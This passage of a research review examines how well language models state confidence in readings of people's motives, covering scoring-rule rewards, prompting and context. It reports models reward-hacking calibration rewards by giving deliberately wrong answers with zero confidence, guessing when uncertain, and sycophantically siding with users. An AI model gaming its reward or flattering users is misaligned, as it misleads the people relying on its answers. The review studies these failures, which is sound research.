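The models' raw guesses were much worse than always giving the average. After the researchers rescaled them using 100 examples, they explained on average 0.5% of the variation between people in the conversations with strangers, 2.0% in the negotiations and 4.2% in the booking conversations. GPT-4o had the best result of any single model, 6.8% in the booking conversations. Human guesses about the strangers, rescaled the same way, explained only 2.7%.

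These results may understate what models can do, because the ratings measured how strong a feeling was more than how sure people were of it. Someone who rates a stranger four out of seven may be quite sure that they like the stranger moderately. Still, the models had whole conversations, or at least several thousand words of them, and a reader of a single message has far less evidence of how sure its author is.

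### Matching the standard to the question

Someone about to send "Fine. Do what you want." needs to know how the recipient is likely to take it. For this purpose, the model's confidence should be checked against the label distribution, preferably from people who resemble the recipient. If six in ten would find the message hostile, the sender has a good reason to rewrite it, even if they mean it kindly. The same standard suits a moderator judging how a post will affect its audience.

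The majority label is appropriate when a majority vote decides the outcome. If a panel of five votes on whether to remove a post, a model that forecasts the result should be checked against the panel's decisions.

The person who receives the message and asks what the colleague meant needs a model that researchers have checked against what authors say they meant. The offensive-language study in the previous section can't show whether a model is calibrated to authors' intent, because its labels came only from readers. Good author labels are harder to collect. Researchers should ask authors what they meant soon after they write the message, in private and before they learn how the recipient reacted, and should accept "I'm not sure" as an answer. Even then, authors who meant to deceive or hurt have the most reason to hide it. Experiments on lying partly avoid this problem by asking people what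 they believe before telling them what to write, but the resulting messages are less natural.

Collecting both kinds of label for the same messages would make the cheaper reader labels more useful. Researchers could find out how often authors were hostile when six in ten readers thought so, and a model could use that figure instead of 60%. They would need to check the figure again in each new setting, because the same split among readers may correspond to a different rate of hostility in an office where hostile messages are common.

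## Which training methods make stated confidence match accuracy?

Once researchers decide what counts as a right answer, they can train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Most of this work uses questions about facts, mathematics or medicine, because a program can check the answers. The methods work well on such questions. Whether they would work on motives depends on the labels and on how common each motive is where people use the model.

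### Why chat models are overconfident

A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further on example conversations and people's preferences so that it responds to requests, a step called instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. It took each model's confidence from the probabilities the model gave the four options.

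The base models had an average calibration error of about 6 percentage points. Instruction tuning made the models slightly more accurate but added 13.1 points to the error. The chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, added another 2.7 points.

Base models are well calibrated only in their internal probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models one option at a time and asked for their confidence as a percentage. The average error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the tuned models in the chat format. Three of every four options were wrong, so a model that expressed high confidence in every option did very badly.

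The tuned models were also more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. Their confidence in the same answer averaged about 18 percentage points higher when it was in the model's turn than in the user's. If the same happens with motives, a chatbot that has just said a colleague is angry will overstate its confidence when the user asks how sure it is.

Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. In this kind of training, a program or another model scores a model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this encourages guessing. A model with a one-in-five chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.2 by answering and 0 by saying it doesn't know. The reward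 also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a lucky guess made with 99% confidence gets the same reward as a correct answer the model had good reason to believe.

People's preferences may have a similar effect. Reward models learn to predict which answers people prefer. Leng and others, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that these models tend to score confident responses higher, whether or not the responses are right.

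Some of the best models of late 2026 still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports how often models guessed when they didn't know the answer on a test of factual knowledge. In November, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. By contrast, Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports a rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, up from 4% for its predecessor.

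A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right, and only one model answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. The wide range of rates suggests that guessing depends on how developers train a model and isn't an unavoidable result of making it more capable. The test covers facts and records whether a model answers at all, so it is only indirect evidence of these models' confidence about motives.

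### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, the one-number correction mentioned in the previous section, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017. It divides the model's raw score z for each possible answer by a number T before turning the scores into probabilities:

P(answer i) = e^(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ ÷ T) over all answers j)

When there are only two answers, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power 1/T. With T = 2, a probability of 95% (odds of 19) becomes 81%, and one of 60% becomes 55%. Researchers choose the T that best fits a set of questions with known answers.

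Rescaling a model's confidence by a single number can correct a model that is too confident in general. But it doesn't change how the model ranks its cases by confidence, so a model that is surer of its wrong readings than of its right ones will stay that way. When there are two possible answers, it also can't move a probability across 50%.

### A reward for honest confidence

Training can change what the model says about its own confidence. Suppose an answer has a true chance p of being right, and the model states confidence q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

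p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

The slope of this curve is 2q − 2p. It is negative when q is below p, zero when they are equal and positive when q is above p, so the penalty is smallest at q = p. The expression also equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p), the form given in the first section.

Squaring the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome is essential. If the penalty were the gap itself, the expected penalty for an answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence q would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q. When an answer is more likely right than wrong, this falls as q rises, so a model that was 60% likely to be right would do best by claiming 100%.

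In training with the Brier penalty, a program marks each answer right or wrong. Over many questions, the model's penalty is lowest when its stated confidence matches its success rate, so nobody has to know beforehand how likely the model is to be right.

Damani and colleagues subtract this penalty from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose the reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² increases with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

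Suppose a model has to say why the colleague wrote "Fine. Do what you want.", and researchers can check its answer against his own reliable account. There is a 60% chance that he was resigned and a 30% chance that he was in a hurry. If the model answers "resigned" with 60% confidence, its reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when it is right and −0.6² = −0.36 when it is wrong. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. The table compares this with the results for other answers and other reward formulas, and its last column replaces the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one.

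| Answer and stated confidence | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Resigned", 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| "Resigned", 90% | 0.60 | −0.33 | 0.27 | −0.38 |
| "In a hurry", 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| An absurd answer, 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If training rewards only correctness, a model gets the same score whether it states 60% or 90% confidence. If training uses only the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the model does best by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, since it can be certain that the answer is wrong. Of the four rewards, only correctness combined with the Brier penalty gives the highest expected score solely to the model's best guess with honestly stated confidence.

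Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model had to judge how well incomplete evidence supported an answer, as a reader of a short text must.

On HotpotQA, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was right 63.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 0.03. For models trained on mathematics instead, the new reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, also with almost no loss of accuracy.

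The model trained on HotpotQA was also tested on six sets of questions from other subjects. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its calibration error on these from 0.40, the untrained model's error, to 0.46. The new reward lowered the error to 0.21, which is still large. On unfamiliar subjects, the model also tended to give contradictory answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

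Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the ordinarily trained model was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

### When it pays to be wrong

Models can learn to give the absurd answer in the table during training. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small models with several rewards and checked whether the models learned to exploit them. When the reward contained only a Brier or logarithmic penalty, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions. By the end of training, a model might answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which incurs no penalty because the answer is wrong and the stated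 confidence is zero.

Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always remove the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers. If q is the model's stated confidence and p is its chance of being right, the logarithmic penalty is −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Like the Brier penalty, it is smallest on average when q = p, but it has no upper limit. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, while the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, a model whose chance of being right is below about 65% scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

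Tan and colleagues found the predicted pattern. On a version of HotpotQA with some sources missing, the model trained for correctness alone got 63% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones right. With the logarithmic penalty added, it got 20% and 2%, and its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell to almost zero. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty also caused large losses on these two sets, because the model then earns more reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. Weighting the Brier penalty equally with correctness, as Damani and colleagues do, kept accuracy close to that of training for correctness alone, as did giving the logarithmic penalty a much smaller weight.

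A quiz with penalties for wrong answers shows why the equal weighting works. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is a threshold announced in advance. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging such quizzes over different thresholds always produces a reward that gives no incentive for deliberate mistakes. If thresholds occur in proportion to 1 − t, so that low ones are more common than high ones, the average is exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues.

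A model trained to judge motives could learn to exploit a bad reward in the same way. If the reward measured only calibration, the model could reply "I can't tell what he meant" to every message without penalty. These replies would seem cautious but wouldn't help the user, even when the message was an open threat.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse. Stating the true probability still earns the highest average reward under all of them, so the unequal penalties matter only because training is never perfect. The models' average confidence mostly shifted in the expected direction. A developer worried about false accusations could penalise overconfidence more heavily, so that the model's remaining errors lean more towards underconfidence.

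### Three other ways to train confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward with no separate reward for correctness, yet its models stay accurate. The model writes its answer first and then states its confidence. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the stated confidence, so the model can't gain anything by changing the answer.

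After Llama 3 8B was trained on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, its calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%, where random confidence scores would give 50%. The training therefore lowered the model's confidence overall and also made that confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

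The researchers also trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. The probe was just as well calibrated on TriviaQA, but on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, its error was 0.48, compared with 0.28 for the untrained model's stated confidence.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, they look at the probability it gives to each number from 0 to 100 as its next word. They then calculate the Brier penalty each number would incur and average the penalties, weighted by those probabilities:

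loss = sum over i of wᵢ(c − i/100)²

Here wᵢ is the probability that the model will say i%, and c is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 70% chance of saying "90%" and a 30% chance of saying "50%", and its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. Training on each question therefore adjusts the probability of every number the model might say, while reinforcement learning only scores the numbers it produces. Over many questions, the loss is smallest when the model always says the number closest to its real chance of being right.

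ConfTuner cut the average calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.28 to 0.11 across five sets of questions, but it cut Qwen2.5-7B's only from 0.38 to 0.29.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) builds on the reward of Damani and colleagues by having the model give a second confidence score, for whether its reasoning is sound. The model loses reward if its answer is right but the two scores differ, or if its answer is wrong and it was confident in its reasoning. This should keep a model from earning the full reward by reaching the right answer through reasoning it doubts.

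After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B was tested on six sets of reasoning and factual questions. Its error was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the model trained with the original reward, and it was about one percentage point more accurate. But a right answer had only a 54% chance of receiving a higher confidence than a wrong one, close to the 50% expected by chance. On these subjects, the model had mainly learned to be less confident in general. The newer Qwen3-8B did better, at 69%.

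The two extra penalties also encourage slight underconfidence. If both have the same weight λ and the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of p ÷ (1 + λp(1 − p)), which is a little less than p. With λ = 0.2 and p = 60%, that is about 57%. Part of the improvement on new subjects may therefore come from the model stating lower confidence in general, which helps if it is still overconfident.

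The table shows the calibration error of stated confidence for each method before and after training. "Familiar" questions are similar to those in training, and "new" ones come from other collections, often on other subjects.

| Method and model | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | New, before | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
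| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Li and colleagues (ConfTuner), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

The rows don't show which method is best, because the models and questions differ. After training, all four models still had average errors of 13 to 21 points on new questions, and some individual results were worse. On CommonsenseQA, the model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained had an error of 29 points, no better than before training, although its confidence had become a better guide to which answers were right.

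All of these experiments used small models, with at most about nine billion parameters, so they don't show whether larger models would transfer the skill better.

### Several motives, each with a probability

A model that gives only its most likely interpretation of an ambiguous message, with 60% confidence, leaves out the interpretations that make up the other 40%. The user may need to know them. If the colleague was most likely resigned but there was a 15% chance he was angry, the recipient might want to check with him before going ahead.

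Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to reason about several possibilities at once and then list them, each with its own confidence. The model earns a point for every correct answer on the list, minus the average Brier penalty:

reward = (number of correct answers) − (average of (qᵢ − cᵢ)² over the list)

Here qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. Suppose the real chances are 40% for resignation, 25% for hurry, 15% for anger and 20% for everything else. A model that states the first three figures has an expected penalty of 0.185. A model that states 90%, 5% and 5% for the same motives has an expected penalty of 0.285, although it also ranks resignation first.

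Saparina and Lapata's method, described earlier, also trains models to list several interpretations, but it doesn't attach probabilities to them.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical cases in which a short description of a patient's symptoms fits several diseases. They compared the new method, which produces a list of three diagnoses, with a model trained to give a single answer, which they sampled three times. The new method found more of the correct diagnoses, an average of 0.77 per list compared with 0.65, and used fewer than half as many words and word fragments. The single-answer model often repeated itself. The new method's calibration error for the first diagnosis on its list was only 0.01, but that diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. A user who only wants the best guess might do better with the single-answer model.

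The method did worse on a version of HotpotQA with at least one of the relevant paragraphs missing. The correct answer was among the model's three suggestions less than 30% of the time, so its three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 100%. But they tended to add up to 100%, and training didn't correct this. The model's calibration error for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model.

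The same habit would be a serious fault in judging motives, because a short list often leaves out the real one. In the example above, a model that forced its three figures to add up to 100% would raise resignation from 40% to 50% and anger from 15% to 19%. That would leave no probability for explanations the user hadn't mentioned, such as the colleague being distracted by bad news. Requiring the model to put a figure on "something else" might help, but researchers would have to test whether it learned to use that figure sensibly.

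### From trivia to motives

The studies above trained and tested models on facts, reasoning, mathematics, medicine and programming, and none checked a model's confidence against what the writer of a message had meant. Lu, Ji and colleagues came closer by training on readers' votes, as described in the previous section.

That experiment shows that this kind of training can work on social judgements, but its models learned to predict readers' judgements. A proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating the probability that its answer will match the label, wherever the label comes from. If 60% of readers find each of a set of messages hostile but only 20% of the authors meant to be, a model trained with the Brier penalty would learn to give a probability of nearly 100% when the label is the majority view of a large panel, 60% when it comes from one randomly chosen reader, and 20% when it comes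 from truthful authors.

Training would also reproduce any errors in the labels authors give their own motives, such as when a hostile author denies being hostile. Using another language model to mark the answers would make labels cheap, but the trained model would learn to predict that model's judgments rather than the author's motive.

Good training should produce a model that expresses low confidence when a text contains little evidence. If half the texts in a collection were deceptive and the model found no usable clues in any of them, it would earn the highest reward by giving a 50% chance of deceit every time. It would be no better at detecting deception, but it would no longer make groundless accusations with 90% confidence.

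Outside such a collection, though, 50% could be far too high. A model trained on a balanced set of examples learns that set's base rate, like the lie detector tuned on a half-and-half test. If half the training messages were hostile, then with the likelihood ratio of four from the first section, the model would give "Fine. Do what you want." an 80% chance of being hostile. In the office where only 5% of messages are hostile, the correct figure is 17%.

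Temperature scaling can't repair this, because no value of T turns 80% into 17%. A developer who knows both base rates can use Bayes' rule instead:

new odds = trained odds × (base odds in use ÷ base odds in training)

Multiplying the trained odds (4 to 1) by the base odds in use (1 to 19) and dividing by the base odds in training (1 to 1) gives odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%. As with the lie detector, this works only if people write much the same way in the training data as in the messages users paste in, and somebody has to measure how common hostility is among those messages.

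A model might also learn to make the correction itself. Researchers could train it on messages from settings where hostility is common and settings where it is rare, and describe the setting in each prompt. The model would then lose reward if it stated the same confidence for the same words in every setting. Without this variety, the model can't learn from the reward that its confidence should depend on where a message comes from.

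Missing context can also be harder to notice when judging motives than when answering trivia. When Damani and colleagues removed a paragraph from a HotpotQA question, the model could often tell that a fact it needed was missing. But a curt email may give no sign that its author faced a deadline. To learn how much to doubt its reading of such emails, a model would need many examples written with and without deadlines, so that its confidence could reflect how often an unmentioned circumstance explains the curtness.

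Collecting those examples may be the hardest part. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions, and Puri and colleagues on 25,000 medical cases. The author-labelled collections described earlier are much smaller: iSarcasm has 4,484 tweets, and Li, Zhou and colleagues' study of emotion has 729 posts. A larger collection would still have to cover many kinds of relationship, since training on one subject has left large errors on others. Researchers could measure that problem by training a model on authors' accounts of workplace messages, for example, and testing its confidence on messages between friends.

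## Do better prompts or more context correct overconfident readings?

Most people who use a chatbot can't retrain it, but they can ask it to think about the same message differently, or tell it more about the author and the situation. Asking it to think differently adds no evidence, so it helps only if the model was misusing the evidence it had. Suppose a model gives "Fine. Do what you want." a 60% chance of being hostile, in the office where 20 of the 115 messages with those words, or 17%, are hostile. A good prompt might bring the estimate down to 17%, but the model would need information from outside the message to identify which 20 are hostile.

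### Listing other reasons for the words

In *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, Mühlenbernd (2026) tested whether models draw social inferences as strongly as people do. The human data came from an experiment in which 371 people read short dialogues and rated a speaker on seven-point scales. In one dialogue, Jamie tells an insurance agent that a stolen bicycle cost either "$500" or "about $500". In another version, Jamie says the same to a friend who is thinking of buying a bicycle. People rated speakers who gave exact figures as more competent, especially when the situation called for precision.

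GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the direction of all ten effects that the experiment had found, but often not their size. Mühlenbernd measured the mismatch as

deviation = average over effects of |model's effect ÷ people's effect − 1|

If people rate the exact speaker half a point more competent and a model rates the same speaker a whole point more competent, the deviation is 1. A perfect match has a deviation of 0. The table shows the results for four prompts.

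| Model | Same instructions as people | Worked example about wording | Knowledge and motives | Both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.48 | 2.09 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

The prompt about knowledge and motives included a warning that the same words can have different causes, and instructions to list two or three plausible reasons for the wording before giving a "balanced" rating. This cut the deviation from the human effects by more than 40% in Claude and Gemini, which had exaggerated them. It didn't help GPT-4o mini, which mostly hadn't exaggerated them. Even with this prompt, Gemini's effects were off by an average of 85% of the human effect.

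The word "balanced" may explain some of the improvement, since it could pull any rating towards the middle. But Claude's ranking of the speakers also moved closer to people's (the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.92), which uniformly milder ratings wouldn't achieve. It's unclear how much the models considered other reasons, because the prompt ended with an instruction to reply with only a number. The models were also scored against other readers' average impression, so a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model had judged Jamie correctly.

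### Asking for confidence before the answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models tend to be more confident in an answer once it appears to be their own. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, avoided this with answer-free confidence estimation, in which a model reads ten questions and, before answering any, estimates how many it could get right. A separate prompt then asks for the answers.

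The researchers tested this method on science questions at high school, college and expert level. Compared with asking for each answer and its confidence together, it reduced the average calibration error from 27 to 14 percentage points for Llama 3 70B, from 33 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 23 to 13 for GPT-4o. (The paper reports a 58% reduction for GPT-4o, but its scores for the individual subjects show that this figure is for Claude.) When the models answered ten questions and estimated their score in the same prompt, their errors were 18 to 39 points, so separating the answers from the estimate seems to matter in itself.

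The method made two of the models underconfident on easy questions. Both got about 90% of the college biology questions right, but Llama's calibration error on them rose from 1 to 17 points and Claude's from 4 to 17. The method also gives only one estimate for ten questions, so it can't show which answers to trust.

Xu and colleagues found that models expressed more confidence when told to answer as an expert and less when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy stayed about the same. A user who begins with "You are an expert in relationships" may therefore get a more confident reading that is no more accurate.

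A similar method for motives would be to first ask the AI how often anyone could tell what an author meant from a message like this one, and then ask for its reading. The study used exam questions, so we don't know whether this would work.

### Telling the model to be careful

Interpretive closure has a medical counterpart that doctors call "premature closure", which means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models for it: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 3. They removed the correct option from some exam questions and let the models abstain. They also used open-ended health questions, including some that doctors had written to provoke unsafe advice.

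Each model received an ordinary prompt and a cautionary one. For the exams, the cautionary prompt required the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the open questions, the instruction was to express uncertainty when information was lacking and to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent. The table shows the five models' average rate of unwarranted answers.

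| Task | Ordinary prompt | Cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| US exam questions without a correct option | 71% | 47% |
| African exam questions without a correct option | 70% | 48% |
| Open-ended health questions | 30% | 23% |
| Questions written to provoke unsafe advice | 78% | 65% |

On exam questions that still had a correct option, caution lowered the accuracy of four of the five models by an average of only one percentage point. Grok 3 lost more accuracy, but it also improved the most, from 75% to 29% on the US questions without a correct option.

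The closest parallel to a pasted message is a health question that lacks important details but shows no sign of danger. With the ordinary prompt, the models answered 73% to 96% of these questions without asking for more information. When questions lacked details but showed signs of urgency, the models gave advice without proper caution only 5% to 36% of the time. A curt email from a colleague also lacks context without looking alarming, so models may be just as quick to interpret it. However, the measure was strict, because it counted even a tentative answer as premature if the model didn't ask for clarification. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested as well as the main judge.

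A rule about when to abstain changes how confident a model must be before it answers, but doesn't necessarily correct its confidence. A model that is wrongly 95% confident that a colleague is angry will still give that answer under a rule that requires 90% confidence.

Warnings against sycophancy have done worse. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 75 questions, each with one well-reasoned reply and one that flattered or placated the user. A model was accurate when it preferred the reply people had judged better. The researchers then gave each model a warning against its typical mistakes, such as an instruction to ignore the user's feelings and concentrate on logic. Accuracy fell from 93% to 61% for Gemma 2 27B, from 83% to 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 88% to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o stayed at 93%, and Mixtral 8×7B got one more question right.

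With so few questions, small changes in score mean little. Some of the scores are also unreliable. Two models scored zero both times, at least one mainly because it didn't reply with a single letter as instructed. The models are old, too. Still, a fall of 32 points is hard to dismiss, and it shows that developers should test a warning before relying on it. Pandey and colleagues got better results by changing a model's internal activity directly, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 67% to about 76%, a gain of only four questions out of 45.

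One difference between the two studies is that Handler and colleagues told the models specifically what to do, such as abstain, and when to do it. A model that is only warned against a bias isn't told how much to correct for it. Asking a model to check its answer can also introduce errors. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites work by Laban and others in which models abandoned correct answers when asked "Are you sure?"

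### Hiding which side is the user's

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured how much a model's verdict on a dispute depends on which side the user is on. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes. Every prompt contained both people's accounts, one labelled "my side" and the other "their side", and asked which the model would support. They then swapped the labels. The model could read both accounts either way, so the swap was no reason for its verdict to change.

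GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B both favoured the user. The swap changed GPT-4.1's log-odds of supporting a given account by 9.3 on average, which is the same as multiplying the odds by about 11,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, the change was 16.1.

Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic biased it against the user, with an average shift of 5.9. Telling it to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, left a bias of 2.5 to 6.6 in the user's favour. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 with every instruction.

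Hiding which person was the user left much less bias than any instruction did. Christian and Mazor gave a fresh copy of the model the same dispute with neutral labels, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and showed its verdict to the original model. GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded verdict 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. Some bias remained, as GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the blinded verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't.

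Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the original model could still see which account was the user's, and that label could have influenced it as it had before. A developer could avoid the problem by giving the user the blinded verdict directly. The software would have to prepare the neutral version, though, because the models rarely consulted a blinded copy on their own and often left out necessary information when they did.

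Newer models may need blinding less. Isley and colleagues tested some on Reddit conflicts and found them no more lenient towards people who told their own story. Blinding also addresses only favouritism. A model that isn't told which roommate is the user can still be far too confident about why either one left the dishes in the sink.

### Context the model writes itself

Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, added an author's goal or a message's context to prompts. The model first infers the goal or summarises the content from the tweet itself, then uses that text as a hint when it classifies the same tweet, so the method adds no new evidence.

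During a wildfire, someone tweeted a link for anyone whose horses needed shelter. Given an ordinary step-by-step prompt, Llama 3 8B classified the tweet as a request for help. When it first wrote that the author's goal was to connect horse owners with shelter, it correctly classified the tweet as an offer. On two sets of wildfire tweets, stating the author's goal first raised Llama's F1 score from 0.81 to 0.89 and from 0.83 to 0.86, and Mistral 7B's from 0.78 to 0.82 and from 0.79 to 0.87. Gains were smaller when the models had to identify a tweet's topic, and less consistent in languages other than English. Telling the models to remove bias from their answers had mixed results and lowered Mistral's scores on both sets of wildfire tweets.

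Salemi and colleagues say the method reduces "social-attribution bias", their term for relying on the wrong kind of explanation for the task. This isn't the fundamental attribution error. When they asked the models which kind of cause mattered for identifying intent, the models gave too little weight to the author's goals.

The method works when the words reveal the goal and the model has overlooked it. But a message like "Fine. Do what you want." doesn't reveal the writer's goal, and a model that first wrote "He wants her to feel guilty" might then treat its guess as a fact and become more confident. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

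### Knowing the author and the setting

Research on people also suggests that new information helps more than new reasoning. *ASIDE* (2026), which concerns conflicts between couples, cites a series of 25 experiments on understanding other people. Participants became more accurate when they got the other person's perspective directly, but not when they only tried to imagine it.

Some information about an author, such as the age group, gender and race that Li and colleagues gave to models, is too general to help much. A record of how the author writes can be more useful. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) trained small neural networks to detect sarcasm from a tweet, from its author's earlier tweets, or from both. They used two datasets, one with 27,177 tweets in which authors marked sarcasm with hashtags and the other with 701 tweets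 that readers labelled. The table gives the best F1 scores.

| Information used | Authors' hashtags | Readers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| The author's earlier tweets alone | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.74 |

For the hashtag collection, a program given an author's earlier tweets, but not the tweet being classified, detected sarcasm better than one given only that tweet. The earlier tweets provided a base rate of sarcasm for each author. If a colleague is sarcastic in half his messages, a reader should suspect sarcasm in the next one before opening it.

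History helped much less with readers' labels, perhaps because the readers didn't know the authors. When Oprea and Magdy relabelled the smaller collection by its hashtags, the best score from history alone rose to 0.83. They take this as evidence that an author's past predicts what the author intends rather than what readers perceive. But relabelling also raised the share of sarcastic tweets from 27% to 58%. If the scores are for the sarcastic class alone, calling every tweet sarcastic would have scored 0.43 before relabelling and 0.73 after, so most of the rise may come from the larger share of sarcastic tweets. The program may also have learned to recognise the kind of person who uses such hashtags, which is easier than telling when that person is being sarcastic.

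Cultural knowledge is another kind of context. Achi (2026), in *The Register Gap*, tested models on 30 invented examples of Nigerian public discourse. "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation, but sarcastic when a customer says it to a mechanic who has returned their car unfixed for the third time. Achi tested each model with and without a guide to Nigerian varieties of English, common intentions and signs of irony.

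With the guide, Gemini 2.5 Flash got much better at identifying the variety of language (from 33% to 73%), and its overall score rose from 73 to 79 out of 100. But its accuracy at identifying the speaker's intention stayed at 87%. The guide didn't improve the overall scores of GPT-5 (68) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (65, then 64). Nearly all the examples described the situation both with and without the guide, so the models already knew whether the speaker was at a graduation or talking to a mechanic. The test therefore shows how little the guide added to that knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much knowing the situation helped. The test is also very small, and Achi alone decided the correct answers.

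More evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will be as confident as it should be. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a series of coin flips and asked for the probability that the next flip would be heads. For someone who begins with no idea how biased the coin is, the right answer is

P(heads) = (1 + heads so far) ÷ (2 + flips so far)

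After eight heads in ten flips, the estimated chance of heads on the next flip is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. The models generally moved in the right direction, but the larger ones often went too far and gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. If models treat messages the same way, a model may be right to become more suspicious after a second cold email but still become too suspicious.

### When one person supplies all the context

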